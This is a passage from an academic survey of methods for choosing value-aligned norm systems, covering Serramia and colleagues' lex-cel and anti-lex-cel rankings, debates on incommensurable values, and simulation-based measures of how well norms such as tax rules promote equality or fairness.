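| {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅} | 2ε₂ | −2ε₁ | 2/3 |

Serramia and colleagues report {n₁, n₄} and {n₁, n₅} as the best solutions. These are correct if only promotion counts, and they were also the answer in 2017. But the new model requires counting demotion too, which makes {n₁} the best solution regardless of the random numbers. Choosing {n₁} also avoids the contradiction in the reported solutions between free crossing and a compulsory form.

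A separate problem is that the constant can now be negative or zero. It was always positive in 2017 because norms could only promote values, but here it is ε₁ − 4ε₁ = −3ε₁. Dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking, so a solver that follows the published formula would choose {n₂, n₄} or {n₂, n₅}, which have the lowest value support. Where promotion and demotion cancel out, the constant is zero and the formula is undefined. The authority could avoid both problems by adding up the absolute values of the norms' value supports.

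Adding n₄ to {n₁} lowers value support from ε₁ to 0, so the model is not monotonic, whereas Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had proved that theirs was. The 2018 paper claims only responsiveness. Losing monotonicity is an advantage here, since an authority can now reject a norm because it harms the society's values.

These results depend on the rates, which are the same for a form that all passengers must fill in and a form that only locals must fill in. If the locals' form demoted free movement at −0.5 instead of −1, the value support of n₄ would be half of ε₂ − ε₁. This is positive in half of all draws, so whether locals have to fill in the form would depend on chance.

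### How long the calculation takes

Serramia and colleagues also tested how quickly a standard solver, CPLEX, could find the best norm system on a desktop computer. They first left out moral values and gave representation and cost equal weight. They generated sets of about 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms, with ten patterns of generalisation, three levels of incompatibility and three budgets. They ran 100 random problems for each of the 270 combinations, or 27,000 in total.

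Problems were harder when they had few generalisations per incompatibility. Choosing a general norm rules out all the narrower ones below it, so the solver has fewer left to consider. An incompatibility between two general norms has the opposite effect, because the solver must then check the narrower norms as alternatives. However, the method for generating problems added incompatibilities whenever it reduced generalisations, so the experiment could not fully separate the two effects. Budget size made little difference. In the hardest cases, the average times were 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000.

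The researchers then added values to the hardest kind of problem, in which no norm generalises another. They used one value for every 33 norms, or about 150 values for 5,000 norms, and randomly generated the preferences between them. In some tests they linked norms to values at random, and in others they fixed the share of norms that supported the most preferred values. The table shows median times in seconds.

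| Norms supporting the most and least preferred values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values in the problem | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
| Assigned at random | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 20% most, 80% least | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |
| 50% most, 50% least | 1.67 | 6.36 | 192.15 |
| 80% most, 20% least | 1.68 | 6.28 | 221.99 |

Values made little difference to the smaller problems. With 5,000 norms, random links increased the median time by 14%, although the paper's text gives an increase of up to 20%. Some problems became easier because the solver can quickly discard norms with clearly lower value support. Three further tests varied how many values the norms related to, and took between 205 and 227 seconds for 5,000 norms.

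All the support rates in these tests were 1, so no norm demoted anything. The tests therefore could not reveal the problem with the negative constant or show how demotion affects solving times.

Gathering the information for the calculation would be slow, even if the calculation itself is quick. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the model on Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public participation in lawmaking, where eleven consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. Even with only ten values, the authority would have to decide on 14,110 support rates before running the solver.

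### Are some values impossible to rank?

The authority might leave a gap because it has not yet made up its mind. Some philosophers think there are also gaps that no amount of reflection could fill. Boot (2017) discusses why this would matter for public policy, starting from a concern of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A government can defend a policy by showing that it does the most for the public good, but when rival policies serve different kinds of good, the government may have no scale on which to compare them.

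Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in several ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves it for values that have no common unit of measurement. For example, we may be able to say that fairness matters more than pleasure, but not that it matters twenty units more. Even a society with a total order of values may have incommensurable values in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for a stronger claim, that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. We will use it in this second sense.

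The best-known argument for incommensurability, called the small-improvement argument, uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. Now suppose a small rise in salary makes the legal career slightly better. If the two careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. But it does not seem to be, so the careers were not equally good.

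A council could apply the same test to two norms. Suppose it cannot choose between a lower speed limit, which promotes safety, and permission to ride in the park, which promotes freedom of movement. If it still cannot choose after someone proposes a slightly safer speed limit, it did not regard the original norms as equally good.

One reply is that the council doesn't know enough to tell whether one norm is better or the two are exactly equal. Some philosophers also argue that the logic of comparison rules out gaps in a ranking, because one of any two things must be at least as good as the other.

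John Broome, among others, attributes the difficulty to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the speed limit is better than the permission. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from real incomparability. Vagueness is also the simpler explanation, since we already know that ordinary words are vague. However, Broome's argument that vagueness excludes incommensurability relies on a principle about comparisons, and other philosophers have offered many counterexamples to that principle.

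Chang accepts that two options can be such that neither is better and they are not equally good, but denies that such options are always incomparable. She thinks they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that one small difference in creativity cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back along the series, she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

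This argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. A series of small steps may likewise lead from comparable to incomparable, even if we cannot say where the change happens.

Chang also raises a difficulty for any ordering of values, complete or not. One thing can be better than another only in some respect, and she argues that the same is true of values. Human life seems more important than the pleasure of a good meal, but an emergency doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day does nothing wrong by working sixteen and having a decent dinner. If she is right, a town could rank safety first when it regulates scooters and still prefer freedom of movement when it decides whether people may swim in the river. Serramia also expects preferences over values to depend on the situation,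 but the 2018 model uses one set of preferences for all the candidate norms.

### Settling unranked pairs at random

Serramia and his co-authors let the authority leave some pairs of values unordered, but their model gives every norm system a number, so any two systems can be compared. Chance determines which value in an unordered pair gets the larger number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of when a choice is justified. On the stricter view, the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, so nobody can justify a choice between incommensurable options. The other view, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, requires only that no alternative is better. On this view, a council that could not rank the speed limit against the park permission could reasonably toss a coin. Chang thinks a choice can be justified if the options are on a par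 but not if they are incomparable.

The 2018 model, however, can favour one of two values that have not been ranked against each other. Suppose the council prefers safety to privacy and has not compared freedom of movement with either. The model adds privacy's number to safety's own random number, while freedom of movement gets only a random number. Freedom of movement then has only a one in six chance of outranking safety. If the council adds courtesy and ranks it below safety, the chance falls to one in twenty-four. The council has said that it cannot compare safety with freedom of movement, but the calculation strongly favours safety because the council ranks other values below it.

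The coin toss causes a different problem for ties. According to the small-improvement argument, a slight advantage should decide between two options if they are equally good, but may fail to if they are incommensurable. The coin toss can stop a slight advantage from deciding even when the options are tied. Suppose the town ranks safety and freedom of movement equally, and both above privacy. One norm fully promotes safety and another fully promotes freedom of movement. If the safety norm also promotes privacy slightly, at a rate of 0.1, it should be the better of the two. But if the coin puts freedom of movement first, the small gain in privacy is rarely enough to compensate, so the better norm loses in nearly half of all draws. Giving tied values the same number would have avoided this.

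Deciding by chance can also leave a town worse off if the town draws new numbers for every decision. Suppose a council that has not ranked safety against freedom of movement considers one replacement for a norm each year. It begins with a norm that promotes freedom of movement. The next year's draw favours safety, so the council adopts a safety norm. A year later the draw favours freedom of movement, and the council adopts a slightly weaker version of its original norm. Each decision is consistent with the council's stated preferences, but the town ends up with a worse norm than it started with.

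Philosophers have discussed the same problem for someone who keeps switching between law and music. Broome argues that choosing law over a musical career also means choosing it over any worse musical career, so the person should stick with law unless they disown the earlier decision. Chang suggests that when reasons don't settle the choice between two options, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to keep to it.

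The council could be just as consistent by drawing the numbers once and keeping them. But its policy on safety and freedom of movement would then rest on a draw that nobody had a reason to prefer, whereas Chang's answer depends on people making a commitment. The council could instead run the calculation many times, list every norm system that comes first in at least one draw, then debate those systems and choose one itself.

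## Ranking norms from the ordering alone, 2020–2021

The methods of 2017 and 2018 turn an ordering of values into numbers and add them up, so the result can depend on the choice of numbers. In 2020 Serramia and colleagues proposed a method that needs no numbers from the authority, only a ranking of the values, a list of the values each norm promotes, and the relations between norms. Under this method, any norm takes priority over any number of lower-ranked norms.

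### Three safety norms against one for free movement

The case for the new method rests on a larger version of the airport border, with seven candidate norms:

| Norm | Rule | Value promoted |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | Permission(all, cross the border) | free movement |
| n₂ | Obligation(all, show an identity document) | safety |
| n₃ | Obligation(all, show a passport) | safety |
| n₄ | Obligation(all, pass a security check) | safety |
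| n₅ | Obligation(all, fill in a customs form) | safety |
| n₆ | Obligation(foreigners, fill in a customs form) | safety |
| n₇ | Obligation(locals, fill in a customs form) | safety |

Norm n₁ is incompatible with all the others. Norms n₂ and n₃ are interchangeable, and n₅ generalises n₆ and n₇.

Suppose the society prefers free movement to safety, so that the earlier formula gives them 2 and 1. Then {n₃, n₄, n₅} scores 3 and {n₁} scores 2, so the society ends up with a passport check, a security check and a customs form even though it puts free movement first. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call norms like these three "mediocre", because they do nothing for the most preferred value but can still win if there are enough of them. They attribute the problem to the addition itself, and expect it wherever people choose things by adding up scores for values.

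The example is weak because it leaves out demotion. In the 2018 version of the border, n₁ also demoted safety and the other norms demoted free movement. With demotion counted, n₁ gets 2 − 1 = 1 and each of the others gets 1 − 2 = −1, so {n₁} wins by 1 to −3. Lesser norms can still outweigh a greater one together when they don't demote the top value, as Anonymous and Lend did when they displaced Register in the scooter town.

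The ordering also does not determine whether one norm that promotes free movement is better than three that promote safety. The result goes against the society's preferences only if the more preferred value should take priority no matter how many norms promote the other. Serramia and colleagues build that assumption into their replacement.

They also object to the support rates that the 2018 model demanded, because turning qualitative judgements into figures tends to introduce errors and biases.

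### From values to single norms

The new method first collects, for each value, all the norms that promote it. It then ranks these groups in the same order as the values. In the border example, if free movement is the top-ranked value, {n₁} ranks above {n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆, n₇}.

The next step is to get from a ranking of groups to a ranking of single norms, which is lifting in reverse. For this the method uses lex-cel (short for lexicographic excellence), a rule that Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published in 2019. Suppose a manager ranks every possible team of Ana, Ben and Cleo:

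{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ≻ {Ana} ≻ {Ben, Cleo} ≻ {Ana, Ben} ≻ {Ben} ≻ {Ana, Cleo} ≻ {Cleo}

All three belong to the best team, but only Ana belongs to the second best, so Ana ranks first. Ben and Cleo both belong to the third. Ben belongs to the fourth and Cleo does not, so Ben ranks second. In general, lex-cel gives each item x a count vector

μ(x) = (c₁, c₂, …, c_k)

where cᵢ is the number of groups on level i that contain x. The item with the larger number in the first place where two vectors differ ranks higher.

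Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, explain the four axioms behind lex-cel:

- Neutrality: names make no difference. If Ana and Ben swap places in every team, they also swap places in the result.
- Coalitional anonymity: the comparison of Ana with Ben depends only on where the teams with exactly one of them stand in the ranking. It does not matter who else is in those teams.
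- Monotonicity: if Ana and Ben are tied and a team with Ana but not Ben moves up, Ana now ranks above Ben.
- Independence of the worst set: if Ana already ranks above Ben, no rearrangement of the teams on the bottom level can change that.

Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti proved that lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies all four.

Lex-cel expects a ranking of every possible group, but the values rank only the groups that promote them. Serramia and colleagues therefore put all the other groups together on the bottom level. Each of the seven norms belongs to 64 groups, which gives these vectors:

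- μ(n₁) = (1, 0, 63)
- μ(n₂) = … = μ(n₇) = (0, 1, 63)

So n₁ ranks first and the other six are tied. The last number can never break a tie, because every norm belongs to 64 groups, so two norms that agree in all the earlier places must also agree in the last.

The ranking of groups is only a first step and does not show which norms to enact together. In the scooter town, Anonymous is the only norm that promotes freedom of movement, while Anonymous and No records both promote privacy. The first step therefore ranks {Anonymous} above {Anonymous, No records}, but the finished ranking reverses that order.

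Trouble also arises if exactly the same norms promote two different values. Suppose Helmet is the only norm for safety, which ranks first, and the only norm for health, which ranks below freedom of movement. The group {Helmet} would then have to stand both above and below the group for freedom of movement. The 2021 version avoids this by counting values instead of groups. The first number in a norm's vector is now how many of the top-ranked values it promotes, the second is how many on the next level, and so on. With the town's usual ordering, safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy, the vectors are:

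| Norm | Count vector |
|---|---|
| Helmet | (1, 0, 0) |
| Register | (1, 0, 0) |
| Anonymous | (0, 1, 1) |
| No records | (0, 0, 1) |

Helmet and Register share first place, followed by Anonymous and then No records.

### From single norms to norm systems

To lift this ranking to norm systems, Serramia and colleagues devised a rule they call anti-lex-cel. It sorts the norms into levels Ξ₁ ≻ Ξ₂ ≻ … ≻ Ξ_r, with tied norms on the same level, and gives each norm system a vector

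η(Ω) = (s₁, s₂, …, s_r)

where sᵢ is the number of norms in Ω from level i. The larger number in the first place where two vectors differ again decides. At the border, {n₁, n₂, n₄} has the vector (1, 2), {n₁} has (1, 0) and {n₂, n₄, n₅} has (0, 3), so they rank in that order. The first is not sound, because n₁ conflicts with both the other norms, so the authority has to pass over it.

The 2020 paper justifies the rule with two axioms:

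- Order dominance: a single norm n ranks above any set that consists only of norms strictly less preferred than n.
- Size dominance: adding a norm always improves a norm system, as in the 2017 model.

In the scooter town, {Helmet, Register, No records} has the vector (2, 0, 1) and {Helmet, Anonymous, No records} has (1, 1, 1), so the town registers its riders. Adding Lend, which promotes freedom of movement, no longer changes this. Lend gets its own level between Anonymous and No records, so the comparison becomes (2, 0, 0, 1) against (1, 1, 1, 1). The 2017 formula favoured the second set by 10 to 9.

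Serramia Amoros proves that if we lift a ranking of norms with anti-lex-cel and then apply lex-cel, we get the same ranking of norms back. But neither anti-lex-cel nor any other rule can undo lex-cel, because many different rankings of groups lead to the same ranking of items.

### Weights that reproduce the ranking

With thousands of candidates, nobody can write out the ranking of all norm systems. Serramia and colleagues therefore return to numbers, but derive them from the finished ranking of norms. Every norm on level i gets the weight

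wᵢ = 1 + the total weight of all norms on lower levels

and the best norm system is the sound one with the greatest total weight. At the border, with free movement first, n₂ to n₇ get 1 each and n₁ gets 7. The solver maximises

7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

under the usual constraints for incompatible and redundant norms.

This works because one extra norm on a level adds more weight than all the norms on lower levels combined. The 2017 formula was lexicographic for the same reason when no value was repeated.

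The weights also follow a simple pattern. If level i + 1 contains m norms, then

wᵢ = wᵢ₊₁ × (1 + m)

When no norms are tied, m is always 1 and the weights double at each step, as the numbers for values did in 2017. Here the weights are assigned to the norms themselves, and no norm can count twice.

Doubling can make the weights too large for ordinary solvers, a practical difficulty that the 2020 paper does not discuss. Fifty norms without ties need a top weight of 2⁴⁹, about 563 trillion. For 5,000 norms, the top weight has more than 1,500 digits, while ordinary solvers work with about sixteen digits. An authority could avoid such numbers by solving the problem in stages. It would find the largest number of top-level norms that a sound system can contain, fix that number, and then do the same for the next level.

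Serramia and colleagues call a norm system's total weight its "value alignment". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of how researchers use that term, finds this definition very different from the others because it concerns preferences between norms. Some other researchers use the term to mean coordinating the objectives of people and machines.

The thesis keeps an additive method alongside the new one, for authorities that can supply figures. Serramia Amoros repaired the additive method by giving tied values the same number and doubling that number from one level to the next, so chance no longer plays a part. The thesis still lists outvoting among the method's limitations. In a test of 10,000 random problems with 500 norms each, a standard solver needed less than a second for the great majority. In the hardest problems, about a tenth of all pairs of norms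 were related, mostly by incompatibility. When a quarter of all pairs were related, and half of those were incompatible, problems with more than 3,000 norms took over an hour.

### The border under three rankings of values

The seven norms form 127 non-empty norm systems, of which 24 are sound: {n₁} and 23 combinations of the safety norms. The society may prefer free movement, prefer safety or rank the two equally.

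| Ranking of values | Levels of norms | Best vector | Best sound norm systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| free movement ≻ safety | n₁, then n₂ to n₇ | (1, 0) | {n₁} |
| safety ≻ free movement | n₂ to n₇, then n₁ | (3, 0) | six, each with three safety norms |
| free movement ~ safety | all on one level | (3) | the same six |

Serramia and colleagues name only two solutions for the second and third rankings, {n₂, n₄, n₅} and {n₃, n₄, n₅}, but their constraints allow six. A best system contains n₄, either n₂ or n₃, and any one of n₅, n₆ and n₇, because each customs form counts as one safety norm regardless of who has to fill it in. A solver could therefore return {n₂, n₄, n₆}, which requires the form only from foreigners, since the ranking doesn't favour requiring it from everybody.

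When the society ranks the two values equally, free movement gets nothing. Three safety norms beat one norm for free movement, which is the outvoting that the method was meant to stop, although here the society has no preference for it to override. The outcome depends on which norms happen to be on the list. Serramia Amoros works through another airport with two norms for each value:

- n₁: Permission(cross the border), for free movement
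- n₂: Prohibition(scan baggage), for free movement
- n₃: Obligation(show a passport), for safety
- n₄: Obligation(scan baggage), for safety

Here n₁ conflicts with n₃, and n₂ conflicts with n₄. A society that prefers free movement gets {n₁, n₂}, and one that prefers safety gets {n₃, n₄}. For a society that ranks the two values equally, the best solutions include both of these and the mixed systems {n₁, n₄} and {n₂, n₃}. This society ranks the values as it did in the seven-norm case, but now it can compromise, for example by letting people cross freely while scanning their bags.

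### What the count leaves out

Counting norms is a poor way to measure what they achieve. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues write that their methods choose whichever level of generality best promotes the most preferred values. The six tied solutions in the border example show that the 2020 method cannot do this when a general norm and a narrow one promote the same value.

It can even favour the narrower rules. Suppose the authority splits the customs form into three norms, one for locals, one for visitors from neighbouring countries and one for all other visitors. The soundness constraint forbids enacting all three, since together they would amount to the general norm, but it allows any two. Two norms count for more than one, so requiring the form from two of the groups ranks above requiring it from everybody. To avoid this, an authority could use the representation power of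 the 2017 model to reward general norms.

The 2020 definition also requires that two incompatible norms never promote the same value. But a rule that everyone drives on the left and a rule that everyone drives on the right are incompatible, and both promote safety. An authority that followed the definition would have to deny that one of them does. None of the proofs depends on this restriction, and Serramia Amoros leaves it out of the thesis. Before then, an authority could have avoided the restriction by declaring the two driving rules interchangeable instead of incompatible, which produces the same constraint in the solver.

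Size dominance matters more in practice, because it brings back the 2017 model's bias towards enacting every compatible rule. Serramia and colleagues assume that all the candidates are beneficial and leave demotion for later, so Register's harm to privacy is again left out.

Priority among norms differs from priority among values. Sealed register promotes both safety and privacy, so it ranks strictly above a norm that promotes only safety. Suppose the town can afford either Sealed register or two other safety norms, Helmet and a speed limit.

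| | Sealed register | Helmet and the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety norms | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy norms | 1 | 0 |
| Vector under anti-lex-cel | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Score under the 2017 formula | 5 | 8 |

Order dominance ranks Sealed register first, and would do so even against ten safety norms. Privacy, the town's least preferred value, thus outweighs any amount of additional support for its most preferred one. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that a norm system is better when it promotes more preferred values. The 2017 formula that the method replaced gives the more natural answer here. A simpler rule would avoid the problem by not ranking single norms. It would count how often each norm system promotes each value, then compare the counts, starting with the most preferred value.

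### Choosing students, teams and norms

The same kind of choice arises outside lawmaking. A headteacher may have to admit a group of students under a policy that ranks their features, such as where they live and what they have studied, without ranking the students themselves. In 2021 Serramia and colleagues described the general form of this task, which they call the dominant set selection problem. It has five ingredients:

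- a set of elements X, such as students or norms
- a set of features F, such as neighbourhoods or values
- a ranking of the features
- a function that lists the features of each element
- a function that determines which sets are feasible, for example because they fit a budget or contain no incompatible norms

One element dominates another if it has more features on the highest level where the two differ. To compare two sets, we list the members of each from best to worst and go down both lists together. At the first pair that differs, the set with the better member dominates. If one list runs out before any pair differs, the larger set dominates. A solution is a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates. Serramia Amoros proves that lex-cel followed by anti-lex-cel produces exactly this ordering.

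The 2021 paper also replaces the two axioms of 2020, which were too weak to single out one rule. For example, they do not determine how {Helmet, Register} compares with {Helmet, Anonymous, No records}. A rule that first looked at which levels a set covers, and counted norms only to break ties, would satisfy both axioms and favour the more varied set. The new list has four axioms:

- Simple dominance: if one norm is strictly preferred to another, the set containing only the first ranks above the set containing only the second.
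- Neutrality: the names of the norms make no difference.
- Size monotonicity: if S is at least as good as S′, then S with anything added is strictly better than S′.
- Independence of the worst elements: if S is strictly better than S′, it remains better when S′ gains any number of norms that are all strictly worse than every norm in S.

Serramia and colleagues prove that anti-lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies all four. The two sets from the scooter town illustrate two of them. {Helmet} is as good as itself, so by size monotonicity {Helmet, Register} is strictly better than {Helmet}. Anonymous and No records are both worse than Helmet and Register. By independence of the worst elements, adding them to {Helmet} does not change this ranking, so {Helmet, Register} ranks above {Helmet, Anonymous, No records}.

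The last axiom, independence of the worst elements, therefore does the most to prevent lesser norms from outweighing greater ones by number. Serramia Amoros confirms that it is indispensable by describing a rule that satisfies the other three axioms. That rule compares single norms by rank but otherwise prefers the larger set. Anyone who thinks that enough lesser norms should sometimes outweigh a greater one has to reject this axiom.

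### Should the higher value always win?

This strict priority is called lexical priority. The usual objection is that a large gain in a lesser value can matter more than a trivial gain in a greater one. Suppose the scooter town has a single bridge, and closing it to scooters would prevent perhaps one grazed knee a year but keep thousands of people from riding to work. If safety ranks first, the method ranks closing the bridge above opening it, but most people who consider safety more important than freedom of movement would still open it.

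Chang distinguishes notable cases of a value, which are exceptionally good, from nominal cases, which barely count. In this example, opening the bridge is a notable gain in freedom of movement, and closing it is a nominal gain in safety. If the notable gain is better, ranking one value above another cannot mean that every gain in the higher-ranked value is better than every gain in the lower-ranked one.

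Defenders of lexical priority can reply that, without it, enough small benefits could justify almost anything. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station while millions watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting the broadcast. Most people think the station should rescue him immediately, however many viewers there are. The case is a strong argument against simply adding up benefits, but it involves severe pain. It doesn't support giving priority to a trivial gain, such as sparing the technician a mild itch.

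John Rawls, the best-known defender of lexical priority, gave basic liberties priority over economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but accepted that a lexical order could not be strictly correct in general. He regarded it as a useful approximation under reasonably favourable conditions. He also warned that unless a principle with priority makes limited demands that a society can meet, the principles below it will never come into play. An unlimited demand for safety fails this test, because a town can always make its streets a little safer.

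A council could follow Rawls by giving priority to something narrower, such as protection from serious injury. Closing the bridge would then not promote the top value, so the council could open it. However, someone has to decide what counts as serious, and a rule that only just qualified would still outrank any number of rules for lesser values. The method also gives each value priority over all those below it, so freedom of movement always outranks privacy, which a defender of basic liberties need not accept.

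Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have long debated whether a good performance on one criterion should make up for a poor one on another. Serramia and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that the answer depends on the context, and they do not claim that strict priority is always right. The rule suits decisions meant to reward excellence, such as awarding prizes or scholarships. Someone who mainly wants to avoid incompetence would need a different rule. Strict priority also seems a doubtful fit for laws, since a town usually wants its rules to work well together more than it wants one outstanding rule.

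Refusing all exchange between values is a definite position about how much they matter, though it can also be defended on the ground that any rate of exchange would be arbitrary when the society has only ranked the values. The weights at the border show that it is a definite position, because 7 is the smallest whole-number weight that lets n₁ outweigh the other six norms combined.

### Degrees without numbers

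The bridge example depends on the difference between a large gain and a small one, which a list of promoted values cannot show. Serramia Amoros therefore developed a version with graded labels, which Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues later published in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (2023). The authority labels the effect of each norm on each value with words such as "strongly promotes" or "slightly demotes". The scale must have as many negative labels as positive ones, with a neutral label in the middle.

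For each level of equally ranked values and each strength of label, the method works out a net alignment:

net alignment = number of values promoted at that strength − number demoted at that strength

These numbers form the norm's profile, with the values on the top level first and, within each level, the strongest labels first. Norms are compared at the first place where their profiles differ. The example below uses the scooter town with two label strengths and the ordering safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy. Each pair in a profile gives the net alignment for strong labels, then for slight ones.

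| Norm | Labels | Safety | Freedom of movement | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | strongly promotes safety | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Register | slightly promotes safety, strongly demotes privacy | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Anonymous | slightly promotes freedom of movement, strongly promotes privacy | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| No records | strongly promotes privacy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

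The ranking is Helmet ≻ Register ≻ Anonymous ≻ No records. The labels now separate Helmet from Register, but Register's slight benefit to safety still outweighs its serious harm to privacy. The bridge would also stay closed, because a slight gain in safety takes priority over even the strongest gain in freedom of movement. Grading refines comparisons within a level of values but does not change the priority between levels.

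Demotion has more influence when values are tied. If the town ranked all three values equally, each norm would have a single pair of numbers: (1, 1) for Anonymous, (1, 0) for Helmet and No records, and (−1, 1) for Register. Register would drop from second place to last.

Serramia and colleagues chose this ordering to prevent trade-offs between labels of different strengths. Among tied values, one strong benefit outweighs any number of slight harms. Trade-offs at the same strength remain, because a strong benefit to one tied value cancels a strong harm to another. A norm that greatly improves safety and greatly restricts movement therefore ranks the same as one that affects neither, and if the first norm also slightly benefited privacy, it would rank higher.

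Negative labels also conflict with the assumption that every extra norm is an improvement. With all three values tied, Register's profile of (−1, 1) is worse than the (0, 0) of a norm that does nothing. Anti-lex-cel uses only the order of the norms, so it still ranks {Helmet, No records, Register} above {Helmet, No records}. The authority has to remove every norm that ranks below a neutral one before lifting the ranking to sets of norms.

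## Working out which values a norm promotes, 2019–2023

In all the models so far, someone must state which values each norm promotes, either as a list or as the support rates of 2018. Two later methods try to derive this information. One simulates what happens under a norm and measures how well the result fits each value. The other starts from how people judge the action that the norm regulates.

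### Scoring a norm by the changes it brings

In *Value alignment*, which dates from 2019, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) treat a value as a preference over states of the world. Someone who values gender equality, for example, prefers a state in which men and women earn equal pay. For each agent and each value, a function Prf(s, s′) measures, from −1 to 1, how much the agent prefers a new state s′ to the old state s.

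Actions lead from one state to another, and norms change where they lead. On payday a worker's money normally grows by the full salary, but under a 20% income tax it grows by only 80% of it. A path is a series of such steps. The alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference over all the steps that are possible once the norm applies:

Algn(n, v) = (the sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) ÷ (the total number of steps)

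A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states the agent prefers. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample of paths of a fixed length.

They test the formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each wins 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector wins 9 and the other player nothing. The candidate norms are no tax, a rising tax (nothing on winnings of 3, 3 on winnings of 6 and 5 on winnings of 9) and a flat tax of one third. One measure of inequality is the gap between the players' totals, divided by the larger total. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and one defects in the second:

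| Tax | Totals after round one | Totals after round two | Inequality after round two | Prf for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 6 | 6 and 15 | 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Rising | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Flat | 4 and 4 | 4 and 10 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | −0.60 |

The flat tax takes the same share from both players, so it does not promote equality in this sense. In 20,000 simulated games of ten rounds, the rising tax ranked first whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, all three norms tied. Sierra and colleagues also tried a weaker reading of equality, in which a player wants it only if they lose nothing by it, and the taxes usually tied. Whether a tax promoted equality therefore depended on how equality was defined and how the players behaved.

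The formula also gives every path the same weight. A lower speed limit that makes crashes rarer but not impossible leaves the same paths open, so the formula doesn't count the reduction in crashes. Sierra and colleagues suggest giving more likely paths more weight when their probabilities are known.

### Changes or final states

Another difficulty comes from scoring changes. Suppose each state has a score f for the value, and Prf is the difference between the new score and the old one, as it is in the table. The scores in the middle of a path then cancel:

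(f(s₁) − f(s₀)) + (f(s₂) − f(s₁)) + … + (f(s_l) − f(s_{l−1})) = f(s_l) − f(s₀)

The score depends only on the first and last states, so a norm that keeps a good situation good gets 0. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, give an example with a self-driving car, although they average within each path before averaging the paths. A rule that the car must always drive slowly keeps it in a safe state, so the rule's alignment with safety is 0. A rule that lets the car drive fast when safe gets about −0.22, because some paths end in an accident. These scores rank the two rules correctly, but a reader could take the 0 to mean that the slow rule does nothing for safety. A rule that kept a dangerous road just as dangerous would also get 0.

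Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, avoid this by scoring the final state itself. In their later notation, the alignment of a norm system N is

Algn(N, v) = the expected value of f_v(final state)

where f_v rates states from −1 to 1 for value v. They estimate the expected value by running many simulations, so likely outcomes automatically count for more. If all paths have the same start and length, and Prf is a difference in scores, the new formula ranks norm systems in the same order as a weighted version of the old one. But a norm that preserves a safe road now gets a high score.

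### Searching for the best tax rules

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), Montes and Sierra object that Serramia and colleagues' earlier models take each norm's support for values as an input without justifying it. They argue that one can tell which values a norm supports only from its outcomes. They also fix the kinds of norm in advance and search for the best numbers to put in them, whereas the earlier models choose norms from a list.

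Their example is a society of 200 agents whose starting wealth is a random amount between 0 and 100. In every round, four norms apply:

- Each of five equal wealth groups pays a set share of its wealth into a common fund.
- The fund grows by 5%, and each group gets back a set share of it.
- Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax, and the authority catches each of them with a set probability of at most one half.
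- An evader who is caught pays the tax plus a fine.

Montes and Sierra score equality as 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1. They count the society as fair if evaders end up poor, so the fairness score is 2 × the share of evaders in the poorest fifth − 1. Without any norms, the society scores 0.34 for equality. It scores −0.59 for fairness because about a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth.

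They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, and tested each candidate in 500 ten-round simulations. In the third search below, they looked for both values together by multiplying the two scores.

| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
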